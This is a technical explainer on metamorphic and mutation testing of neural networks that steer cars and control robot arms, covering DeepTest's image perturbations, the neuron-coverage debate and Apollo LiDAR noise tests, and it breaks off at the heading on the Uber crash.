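# Metamorphic and mutation-based testing of deep learning and robot control systems

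## What the method checks and why it is needed

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody can say what the correct output is. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Researchers devised it for ordinary programs in the 1990s and have since applied it to deep neural networks, including ones that steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms. The behaviour of these networks comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. Mutation analysis is an older technique for judging the tests. The tester deliberately puts faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect.

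### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a list of expected figures. *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century* (Chen and Tse, 2021) defines the *oracle problem* as a situation where no oracle exists or applying one takes too long.

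Some neural networks receive a photograph from a car's front camera and return a steering angle. Nobody wrote rules for such a network, so there are none to check it against. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest for these networks, argue that writing a full specification would mean recreating the logic of a human driver. Recordings of human drivers help, but they cover only the roads and weather those drivers encountered. The recorded angle is also only one of several acceptable ones, since a car can safely tolerate small variations. If the human steered 4.0 degrees and the network returns 4.6, we cannot tell from the recording alone whether that is an error.

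A robot arm told to pick up an apple outputs a movement, and a great many movements end with the apple in the gripper. A tester can easily check afterwards whether the apple left the table. But Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, point out that somebody has to define such a check, or test oracle, for each instruction, and that it does not assess the movement itself, so it misses a detour or a collision along the way.

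### From the sine function to a network

The usual example is a program that computes sines. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) ask whether −0.5365 is the right answer for sin(12). Most people could not tell without a second sine program, but they can use the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x), which holds for every x. The tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12 (about −8.858), then compares the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty, even if the tester knows neither true value.

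The equation is a *metamorphic relation*, a property that must hold between the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related in a known way. The run on 12 is the *source test* and the run on π − 12 is the *follow-up test*. A pair of runs that breaks the relation is a *violation*. A relation can also be an inequality. Segura and colleagues also give one for search engines, where adding a keyword should never increase the number of results. Google satisfied this relation when it returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

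For a network f the recipe is the same. Take an input x, apply a change t to get x′ = t(x), compute f(x) and f(x′), and check a stated condition on the two. If t darkens a photograph and f returns a steering angle, the condition might be

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is the *tolerance*, the amount by which the outputs may differ before the difference counts as a violation. Nothing in this formula refers to the correct angle, so any folder of unlabelled photographs can supply source tests. The tester can also apply the change repeatedly, as *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, describes, and get a whole series of follow-up tests from one source.

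The idea goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). The oracle problem was only part of their motivation. Testers usually set aside a test once the program had passed it, and they wanted to get more out of those passed tests by building new ones from them. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three particular equations, it returns (0, 0, 1/3), which can be confirmed as correct by substitution. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, yet the program then reports that there is none. The relation between the two tests exposed the fault even though the source test had a usable oracle and the program had passed it.

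Testers had checked numerical programs against mathematical identities before 1998. According to Segura and colleagues, Chen and colleagues generalised this approach from identities to relations of any type. By 2021 Chen and Tse had counted more than 440 papers on the technique, and they list Facebook, Adobe and NASA among its users.

### Invariance relations and change relations

An *invariance relation* is a metamorphic relation under which the output should stay the same, within the tolerance. For example, adding rain to a photograph of a road should hardly change the steering angle. Similarly, placing an extra object on the table, well away from the apple, should not change the robot arm's path.

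A *change relation* requires the output to change in a stated direction or by a stated amount. Insert a red traffic light ahead of the car, and its speed should drop. Move the apple, and the arm's path should move with it. Valle and colleagues write this last relation with two limits,

α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖

where ‖Δp‖ is how far the apple moved, d is the distance between the old path and the new one, and α and β are constants that the tester picks. The lower limit catches an arm that barely reacts, the upper one an arm that overreacts.

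Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the same split for language models in *Beyond Accuracy*, separating "invariance" tests from "directional expectation" tests. They ran both on commercial programs that rate the sentiment of a text. In one invariance test, switching place names in tweets about airlines should not have changed the rating, but Google's program changed it in 20.8% of cases. In one directional expectation test, adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not have made the rating more positive, and the same program failed in 34.6% of cases.

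Which of the two kinds of relation applies to a change depends on the output the tester measures. Rain should not change the steering angle but arguably should lower the speed. In a test on text, *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) replaces "good" with "great" in a film review and expects the same prediction. That is reasonable if the output is a positive or negative label. If the output is a score between 0 and 1, "great" should probably score higher.

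### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose a tester runs a steering network on four photographs and on altered copies of them. A driving instructor then works out what the car would have done on each altered copy. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scene and change | Difference in angle | Result on the road | Tolerance 1° | Tolerance 2.5° | Tolerance 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide road, dusk | 0.5° | stays in lane | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
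| Wide road, rain | 3° | stays in lane | false alarm | false alarm | satisfied |
| Narrow bridge, fog | 2° | scrapes the railing | fault found | fault missed | fault missed |
| Sharp bend, rain | 9° | leaves the road | fault found | fault found | fault found |

A *false alarm* is a violation where the system behaved acceptably. The tight tolerance finds both faults but raises one false alarm. The loose one raises no false alarm but misses the fault on the bridge, and the middle one raises the false alarm and also misses that fault. No single tolerance classifies all four pairs correctly, because a harmless difference of 3 degrees on the wide road is larger than a harmful one of 2 degrees on the bridge. Tian and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their steering networks. A report should therefore state the tolerance next to any count of violations.

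Two runs of a robot arm on the same input may differ, so the tolerance also has to allow for that variation. Running the source test more than once helps a tester estimate how much of a difference comes from the changed input.

In a change relation, by contrast, raising the threshold can make the test stricter, as with the rule "the car must slow by at least 2 metres per second". One-sided relations forbid only a change in the wrong direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses the form f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε. If f is the predicted risk of death and x′ is patient record x with ten years added to the age, the predicted risk may rise or stay level, but may fall by no more than ε.

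### What a violation proves

For the sine program, a violation beyond rounding error proves a fault because sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a theorem. Relations about driving are rarely theorems, so a violation proves a fault only if the system is required to satisfy the relation and the follow-up is *valid*, meaning that the changed input could occur in practice and the relation applies to it.

*Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily even a correct calculator program can fail a metamorphic test because the relation being tested is wrong. The program added, subtracted and multiplied two numbers, and was tested on 100 random pairs of digits. Under one relation, multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. For addition, this was true in 99% of cases and failed when both digits were 0, since 0 + 0 stays 0. Under another, adding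 the same constant to both inputs should leave the result unchanged. This failed every time for addition because it is true only of subtraction.

Photographs produce subtler cases. If a road scene is tilted by 3 degrees, the correct steering angle should stay about the same. At 30 degrees, as Tian and colleagues concede, the correct angle can't be determined without looking at the content of the picture, so they left such violations out of their bug count. The rate of false alarms varies with the relation and the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports the one large hand count among recent studies. Evaluators reviewed 967 violations and judged 62% of them to be true faults. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of the rest. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for cars or robot arms, but the result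 suggests treating a raw count of violations as an upper bound on the true faults among them until someone has checked a sample.

Even when a violation is genuine, comparing the two runs does not show which one went wrong. A steering network may have misjudged the original photograph, although testers tend to assume it misjudged the altered one.

A satisfied relation proves much less. A program that mistakenly returns 2 sin(x) passes the sine test for every x. A steering network that returns "straight ahead" for every photograph satisfies every invariance relation at any tolerance. It also satisfies the one-sided relations above, because its output never changes in the wrong direction. Only a relation that requires some minimum change will detect the fault. This matters in practice because researchers have found robot models that largely ignore parts of their input. A network can also satisfy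 an invariance relation by making the same mistake on both inputs, such as steering at the same kerb in sunshine and in rain.

Satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be correct. *Gimitest* adds that many of the relations testers can think of reveal few faults, because they concern trivial properties or set too wide a criterion for a violation.

### Two meanings of "mutation"

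This literature uses the word *mutation* in two senses. An *input mutation* is a change to a test input or test scene, such as added rain or an extra object on the table. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) calls this "data mutation" and describes how Zhu combined it with metamorphic relations in 2015. Input mutation leaves the program under test unchanged, and the result is evidence about that program.

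*Mutation analysis* deliberately damages the program rather than changing its inputs. In ordinary code, the tester might replace an "and" with an "or". In a neural network, the tester could add noise to some of the weights. Each damaged copy is a *mutant*, and a test set that detects the damage *kills* it. The share of mutants killed is evidence of how well the tests detect faults. For example, a test set made up entirely of invariance relations would fail to kill a mutant network that always steers straight ahead, because its output never changes. The tester would learn that the set also needs change relations, which require the output to change.

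*Fuzzing*, the third technique that shares this vocabulary, means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed data and watching for crashes. Some fuzzers generate their data from scratch, and others alter existing samples, which is a form of input mutation. Fuzzing differs from metamorphic testing in its oracle. A fuzzer needs only to detect that the program has crashed or hung, but a steering network given a photograph of pure noise returns an angle as it would for any other picture, and fuzzing can't judge whether that angle is acceptable. Because a metamorphic relation can, researchers often combine the two, using random generation to produce the inputs and the relation to check the outputs.

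### How testers run cars and robot arms

A *single-frame test* feeds a network recorded images and reads its output, but the output has no effect on the next image. A tester can run thousands of these tests cheaply, without a car. However, the size of an error in one frame is a poor guide to its consequences. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading 2 degrees off drifts about half a metre sideways in one second. If the network corrects itself in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, the drift is under 2 centimetres.

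In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what its sensors pick up next, either in a simulator or in the real world. Small errors can then build up or cancel out, as they would on a road. Once the two runs diverge, their later inputs differ because of both the tester's change and the system's earlier actions. This makes the runs harder to compare, so testers usually compare whole paths or final outcomes.

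A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, the model receives the current images, the instruction and a reading of the robot's posture, and returns a short batch of motor commands (Valle and colleagues cite 4 for one model and 50 for another). The robot carries out the commands, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats, so a robot controlled this way always runs in a closed loop.

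Most benchmarks for these models rely on a *success check*, a programmed test of the final state, which papers also call a symbolic oracle. This is straightforward in a simulator, because the software tracks the exact position of every object. For the picking-up task in Valle and colleagues' experiments, the robot must grasp the object and lift it at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames; another task requires one object to end up within 5 centimetres of another. An arm that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the apple still passes. A relation on the arm's path may detect this if the arm moved differently in the source test. If the arm misses the apple in the same way in both runs, an invariance relation still holds, but the success check detects the failure.

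## Steering networks tested with altered photographs: DeepTest, 2018

Tian and colleagues published DeepTest at a software engineering conference in 2018 and described it as, to their knowledge, the first systematic and automated tool for testing cars steered by neural networks. All its tests use single frames, so they do not show whether a wrong steering angle would lead to a crash. Later work studied this with closed-loop tests.

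### Three networks from the Udacity challenge

Udacity, an online school, had run an open competition to predict a human driver's steering angle from images taken by a camera at the front of the car. Tian and colleagues tested three of the leading entries, Rambo (second place), Chauffeur (third) and Epoch (sixth). They chose these three because all used the only software library DeepTest supported.

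Epoch, the simplest, is a single convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture, and has 2,500 neurons. Chauffeur uses a convolutional network of 1,427 neurons to condense each picture into a list of features, and a recurrent network of 513 neurons, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to calculate the steering angle from the last 100 pictures. Rambo runs three convolutional networks side by side, the largest with 13,473 neurons, on the differences between three consecutive pictures.

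The steering angles in the Udacity data run from −25 to 25 degrees, and the competition entries divide them by 25 to scale them to between −1 and 1. The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the network's angle and the driver's. Tian and colleagues measured 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch, which they trained themselves because its weights were not available. On this scale, an error of 0.06 corresponds to a typical miss of about 6 degrees, which is decent for a competition entry but not for a finished product.

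### Nine changes to a photograph

DeepTest can brighten a picture, raise its contrast, blur it, add fog or rain, shift it, enlarge it, shear it (slant it sideways) or rotate it. Brightening adds a constant to every pixel, and raising the contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Tian and colleagues created the fog and rain by combining several Photoshop filters.

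The other four changes move pixels around, and a small matrix describes each of them. For the shift and the rotation, the matrices are

```
shift:   | 1  0  tx |      rotation:   | cos q   −sin q   0 |
         | 0  1  ty |                  | sin q    cos q   0 |
```

Multiplying the shift matrix by a pixel's position, written (x, y, 1), gives (x + tx, y + ty), so every pixel moves by the same amount. The rotation matrix gives (x cos q − y sin q, x sin q + y cos q), which turns the picture by the angle q.

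Both crudely imitate a camera that somebody has knocked or mounted slightly wrong. If a real camera moves 10 centimetres to the left, a nearby kerb moves much further across the picture than a distant house does, but the matrix moves both equally. Reproducing this difference takes a three-dimensional model of the scene, which later tests of drones used.

### Searching for combinations that activate new neurons

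Testers of ordinary software often measure how many lines of code their tests execute. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because every photograph passes through the same lines and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore* (2017), an earlier testing tool, Pei and colleagues proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeds a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set at 0.2. Full coverage can be hard to reach. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks.

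Tian and colleagues assumed that a network behaves alike on pictures with similar coverage. A tester should then learn more from a picture that activates new neurons, and DeepTest searches for such pictures as follows:

1. Take a photograph from the stack of those still to explore.
2. Pick two changes, each with a random setting. If a change has already worked on this photograph, try it again first; otherwise pick at random.
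3. Apply both. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier test activated, keep it as a new test, remember the two changes, and put the new picture on the stack.
4. If it does not, count a failed try. After a fixed number of failures, move on to the next picture.

The search is *greedy* because it accepts every immediate gain and never plans ahead. Kept pictures go back on the stack, so changes can build up. For example, the search may brighten a photograph, tilt the result and then brighten it again. The published code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, allows ten tries per picture and draws rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. (Its script for Chauffeur also departs from the paper by applying each change afresh to the parent picture, so two changes combine only when a kept picture becomes a parent itself.) No step checks whether the result still looks like a road.

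In the first coverage experiment, Tian and colleagues applied seven of the changes, leaving out fog and rain, to 1,000 photographs at ten settings each, producing 70,000 variants. Different changes activated different neurons in every part of the three systems except Chauffeur's recurrent network, which also uses earlier frames and so is hard to influence by altering just one. They then compared three sets of pictures built from 100 photographs.

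| Network | Originals only | 70 altered copies of each | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (convolutional part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search covered more neurons with far fewer pictures: 254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, against 7,000 altered copies.

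### From "same angle" to a relation with a tolerance

The simplest relation is θₜ = θₒ, where θₒ is the network's output on the original photograph and θₜ is its output on the altered copy. This relation would count even harmless differences as failures, so Tian and colleagues added a tolerance based on the network's own accuracy. A network misses the driver's angle by some amount even on unaltered photographs, so they accepted errors of a similar size on altered ones.

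Let h be the angle that the human driver chose for a photograph. The mean squared error on n originals is

MSE(originals) = (1/n) × the sum of (h − θₒ)² over all n photographs

and the relation for each altered photograph is

(h − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE(originals)

where the tester chooses λ. A larger λ tolerates larger errors.

Chauffeur has a mean squared error of 0.06, so with λ set to 5, the limit on the right-hand side of the relation is 0.30. In an invented example, the driver steered 5 degrees to the left, which is 0.20 on the scaled range, and the network returns 0.28, or 7 degrees to the left, for the original photograph. With rain added, the network returns −0.40, or 10 degrees to the right. The squared error is (0.20 + 0.40)² = 0.36, which exceeds 0.30 and violates the relation. With fog added, it returns −0.30, or 7.5 degrees to the right. The squared error is 0.25, so the relation holds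 even though the network steers right where the driver steered left. At this setting, the network can miss the driver's angle by up to 13.7 degrees without DeepTest reporting a violation.

The tolerance also grows with the network's mean squared error. Epoch's error is twice Rambo's, so at the same λ its tolerance is twice as large. A lower violation count for Epoch is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust than Rambo.

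This version of metamorphic testing still needs an oracle, since h appears in the inequality. The tester doesn't have to find the correct angle for a road in artificial rain, but must assume that the angle recorded for the original photograph still applies. Every source photograph therefore needs such a label. The network's output on the original enters the inequality only through the average. Because it uses labels, this relation can catch a network that makes the same bad mistake on both pictures, which an invariance relation misses.

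### The second threshold, and which changes are fair

The recorded steering angle is no longer correct for some altered photographs. Suppose a straight road vanishes at a point 200 pixels above the centre of the picture. Rotating the picture by 3 degrees around its centre moves that point about 10 pixels sideways, but rotating it by 30 degrees moves the point 100 pixels, and the road then seems to run off to one side. A network that steers to follow the road is responding reasonably to the picture, but the label is still "straight ahead", so DeepTest would raise a false alarm.

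To weed out such cases, Tian and colleagues added a second threshold. They call it ε, though it is not the tolerance ε of the previous section. For each change at each setting, such as rotation by 6 degrees, they computed the mean squared error over all the photographs altered in that way. They counted violations for that setting only if

|MSE(altered) − MSE(originals)| ≤ ε

The filter is meant to discard changes that alter the correct steering angle. After such a change, the network's answers will differ from the old labels on many photographs, and the average error will jump. But the average also jumps when the labels are still right and the network handles the change badly. If a slight blur caused large steering errors on nine photographs out of ten, the filter would discard the blur, and the worst fault in the experiment would go unreported.

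Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog and rain, where they were confident that the correct angle stays the same. They also did not apply it to the guided search, because its pictures may combine several changes and they could not filter out a single one. The guided search therefore had no protection against large tilts, even though it can tilt a picture by 30 degrees and then tilt it again.

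Later researchers made this decision by eye. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and kept 32. They dropped reflection, along with rotation and shear, which are among DeepTest's nine, because such distortions can leave even a human unable to give a valid driving command. They also dropped one blur that took too long to compute and two kinds that rely on generative models, which other researchers have used to add weather. For the rest, they set the maximum strength at the highest level where they could still make out the scene.

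They then applied the changes continuously while separately trained copies of the same network design drove in two simulators. On unaltered pictures, both copies finished every test road. With shifted pictures, one finished 20% of its runs and the other 64%. With fog, the figures were 54% and 90%. The harm a change does therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular network and setting, so we should be cautious about reading DeepTest's counts as a ranking of dangerous conditions.

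### Violations and false alarms

The number of violations DeepTest finds depends strongly on the two thresholds. The table shows some of the results for all three networks combined. The columns with a value of ε cover the seven simpler changes.

| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
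| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 7 | 13 | 89 | 189 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

With ε at 0.03, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the violations for simple changes from 23,391 to 3. The counts for fog and guided search fall much less, so many of those errors must be very large. Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 for their total of 6,339 violations. (Their text swaps the counts for fog and rain, but their tables agree with each other.)

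Of these 6,339 violations, 4,112 (65%) came from Rambo in fog. In rain, Rambo produced 27 and Chauffeur 650. Rambo works from the differences between frames, and fog flattens contrast, which may partly explain Rambo's high count in fog.

The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.41 on the violating pictures and 0.035 on their originals, or typical misses of about 16 and 5 degrees. The first figure is high partly because DeepTest selects these pictures for their large errors. The second is more informative because it is lower than the average error of any of the three networks, so they had handled these scenes well before the alteration.

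Tian and colleagues then looked through the reported violations by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

| | Simple changes | Guided search | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 330 | 820 | 741 | 4,448 | 6,339 |
| False alarms | 27 | 46 | 23 | 34 | 130 |
| Share | 8% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

This is far better than the 38% false-alarm rate in the previous section's hand count for language models. The loose tolerance helps, since an error of more than 13 degrees is seldom harmless. But the tool's developers did the judging, and they had to decide from still pictures whether a steering angle was safe. They call the exercise subjective and approximate.

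### Retraining on fog and rain

The last experiment tested whether training on altered photographs can improve a network. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to the photographs from one recording, retrained Epoch on a random 66% of the altered photographs together with its original training data, and tested it on the remaining 34%. The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On unaltered photographs it fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

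The gains in fog and rain are large, but the test was easy, so they show only that Epoch can learn these particular effects on this road. The same Photoshop effects produced the training and test pictures. Because the split was random within a single recording, many test pictures probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a harder version. They retrained a steering network on generic image changes, then tested it on different roads in weather the simulator generated. The share of roads it completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear conditions, so some of the improvement must come from the extra driving data rather than the altered pictures, but the gains in bad weather were much larger.

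### Does neuron coverage lead to faults?

DeepTest uses neuron coverage to guide its search, but the paper gives little evidence to support this choice. Tian and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between coverage and steering angle in all three networks, but it is strong only in Epoch (0.78) and close to zero in Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). They did not compare the guided search with a random search of the same size, so there is no way to tell how many of the 820 violations are due to the guidance.

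Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that earlier tools had probably found faults because they searched for pictures that fool the network, not because they achieved high coverage.

The most thorough criticism came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attack algorithms, which compute small changes to a picture that make a network fail, and added a term that evens out the activity within a layer. Giving this term more weight tends to raise coverage. They used the modified algorithms to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each for eight networks, including two steering networks that ran on Udacity photographs. If coverage is a good guide, the sets with higher coverage should contain more successful attacks.

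Attack success mostly did not rise with coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues computed 64 correlations between the two, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, none was higher than 0.30. Averaged over all networks, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% of the time at its strongest setting. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural pictures.

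They explain simply why maximising coverage can backfire. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, and the search gains no further coverage from trying either object alone. Many real neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it even less clear what covering one of them achieves.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published code of DeepTest and DeepXplore. Many of the resulting driving scenes were completely white but kept their original steering labels. In DeepTest, repeated changes could easily cause this, because the code allows contrast factors of up to 1.9, and three such steps in a row multiply a pixel's brightness by almost 7. A completely white picture has no correct steering angle, so a violation on one is meaningless. This result is hard to reconcile with the only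 46 false alarms that Tian and colleagues found among the guided pictures, although the two groups examined different pictures.

The criticism is limited because the "defects" in the 2020 experiment were successful attacks with computed noise, not errors in rain or fog. Harel-Canada and colleagues also explicitly do not claim that coverage is useless. The criticism doesn't affect most of DeepTest's findings, because coverage influenced only which pictures the guided search kept, and 5,519 of the 6,339 violations came from fog, rain and simple changes that involved no guidance.

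Later studies have mostly supported the critics. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven search finds fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient of the network's error. Defenders of coverage looked for a better measure, and in 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC). It measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together, rather than dividing neurons into active and inactive. In their experiments, it outperformed the older measures.

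Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that this measure has problems of its own. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a value of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the value to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and ignored any test that did not raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues fed the same images to a network in 20 random orders, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

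Kim and colleagues also object to how both sides have judged coverage. They see no reason why coverage and fault detection should always rise together, since a test set made up only of rare and difficult cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but it gives less support to DeepTest, which uses coverage to find faults. For that purpose, Kim and colleagues recommend checking directly whether a coverage measure responds to test sets that reveal more faults, using real faults or ones that researchers have deliberately put into the network.

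## Stray laser points and missing obstacles: Baidu Apollo, 2018

DeepTest examined competition entries that processed photographs. *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (Zhou and Sun, 2019) tested Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving software, which ran on real cars. The tests covered the part of Apollo that finds obstacles with *LiDAR*, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with a position in space and a brightness, called its intensity. One frame contains more than 100,000 points, and the sensor delivers over a million per second, so nobody can check by hand whether the software has interpreted them all correctly.

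### From laser points to obstacles

Zhou and Sun ran three successive stages of the software, which Baidu describes in Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, part of its documentation.

The *region-of-interest filter* uses a detailed map to find the points that lie over roads and junctions. It divides the ground around the car into 25-centimetre squares and marks each one as inside or outside the drivable area. Later processing steps should ignore points outside this area, such as those from buildings and trees.

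The *segmentation network* works on a top-down grid of 512 by 512 cells that extends 60 metres from the sensor in each direction. Apollo describes each cell by eight numbers, including the height of its highest point, the mean intensity and the number of points. A convolutional network uses these numbers to estimate how likely the cell is to belong to an object, where that object's centre lies and what type of object it is. Apollo then groups cells that point to the same centre and discards any group with a confidence score below 0.1 or fewer than three points.

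The *box builder* draws the smallest possible box around each remaining group. In the full system, a tracker then follows each obstacle from frame to frame, and a fusion step adds the radar's detections. Zhou and Sun tested neither step.

### Adding points where they should not matter

Take a frame A and make a copy, A′, with a few extra points outside the region of interest. Let O and O′ be the sets of obstacles that Apollo finds in the two frames. The metamorphic relation is

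O ⊆ O′

which means that every obstacle found in A must also be found in A′. The relation is one-sided, since it allows new obstacles to appear but none to vanish. It has a firmer basis than most relations about driving, because Baidu's own description of the filter implies it.

The source tests came from a demonstration recording that Baidu's engineers made one morning in September 2017. Zhou and Sun tested three noise levels, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 points outside the region of interest, and drew 1,000 frames at random for each level. They chose each added point's height at random between the lowest and highest points in the frame, and its intensity in a similar way. Each frame had a source test and a follow-up test, for a total of 6,000 runs.

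| Added points | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Frames that lost obstacles, out of 1,000 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 | 33.5% |

Cars vanished most often, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and objects of unknown type. In one frame, ten added points were enough to remove a pedestrian. In another, 1,000 points removed three cars.

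The rates are percentages of frames, so 2.7% does not mean that Apollo lost 2.7% of pedestrians. They also rise more slowly than they would if every added point carried the same independent risk. In that case, 2.7% for 10 points would imply about 24% for 100 points and 94% for 1,000. Perhaps only some frames contain an obstacle so close to a detection threshold that a small disturbance removes it. Some of the 27 losses may also be unrelated to the added points, if Apollo's output varies slightly between identical runs. Zhou and Sun do not report running the unchanged frames twice to check.

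They did not trace the cause either, but Apollo's documentation describes a possible one. According to its main text, only points inside the region of interest go to the network. But the setting "use_full_cloud", on by default, makes Apollo calculate the eight numbers from all the points in the frame. A stray point beside the road then changes the numbers for its cell. Because a convolutional network combines each cell with its neighbours, this can alter the predictions for cells on the road. If the tested version used this default, the filter did not keep the added points out of the network's input.

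### What a count of obstacles misses

To check the subset relation, a tester has to match each obstacle in O with one in O′, even though its box may have shifted slightly. Zhou and Sun avoided this by comparing only the number of obstacles. If O ⊆ O′, then O′ has at least as many obstacles as O, so a drop in the number proves that the relation is broken. But the relation can also be broken without a drop, as these invented cases show.

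| Found in the original | Found with added points | Count check | Subset check |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, pedestrian | car | violation | violation |
| car, pedestrian | car, phantom obstacle | satisfied | violation |
| car, pedestrian | car, pedestrian, phantom obstacle | satisfied | satisfied |
| car, phantom obstacle | car | violation | violation |

In the second case, the pedestrian is no longer detected, but a phantom obstacle keeps the total at two. Splitting one car into two boxes would hide a missing obstacle in the same way. The true rate of subset violations is therefore at least as high as the published rate, and the difference may be larger at 1,000 points if more noise also creates more phantoms.

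In the fourth case, both checks report a violation even though the original run contained the mistake and the added points removed it. This is still a fault because irrelevant points changed the result, but it is not a missed pedestrian.

Later tools match the boxes but allow them to shift slightly. *MultiTest* (2024), a tool for systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, does not require identical outputs because slight shifts in the boxes would cause many false alarms. A common measure is *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, count an object as detected if this value exceeds 0.5. With this tolerance, the subset relation becomes "every box in O overlaps sufficiently with a box in O′", and each box in O′ should be matched only once, because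 otherwise one large box could count as a match for two pedestrians.

### Could the added points be real?

Zhou and Sun argue that the extra points could represent airborne particles or sensor noise. Their extreme example is an insect 100 metres away, which should not stop a car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

The smallest number of points is realistic. In *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2025) use a rate of one false point in 10,000 from a LiDAR manual, or about ten per frame. The largest number, 1,000 points, is a hundred times that.

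The stray points' positions are less realistic. A laser pulse travels in a straight line and can't return a point from behind a solid wall, but placing points at random can put one there. Reflections from rain or fog also tend to come from close to the sensor, which is why *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) places its artificial reflections there. Even the insect is a doubtful example, because with Apollo's default settings a point 100 metres away falls outside the network's grid.

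The filter should discard points outside the region of interest wherever they came from, so even an implausible point can expose a fault in it. But the violation rates do not measure how often Apollo would lose an obstacle on a real road.

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Apollo's perception team replied that "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the network with data augmentation, or training on altered copies of existing data. The documentation describes the published network as a sample for experiments only, so the networks in Baidu's own cars may have behaved differently.

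### The Uber crash

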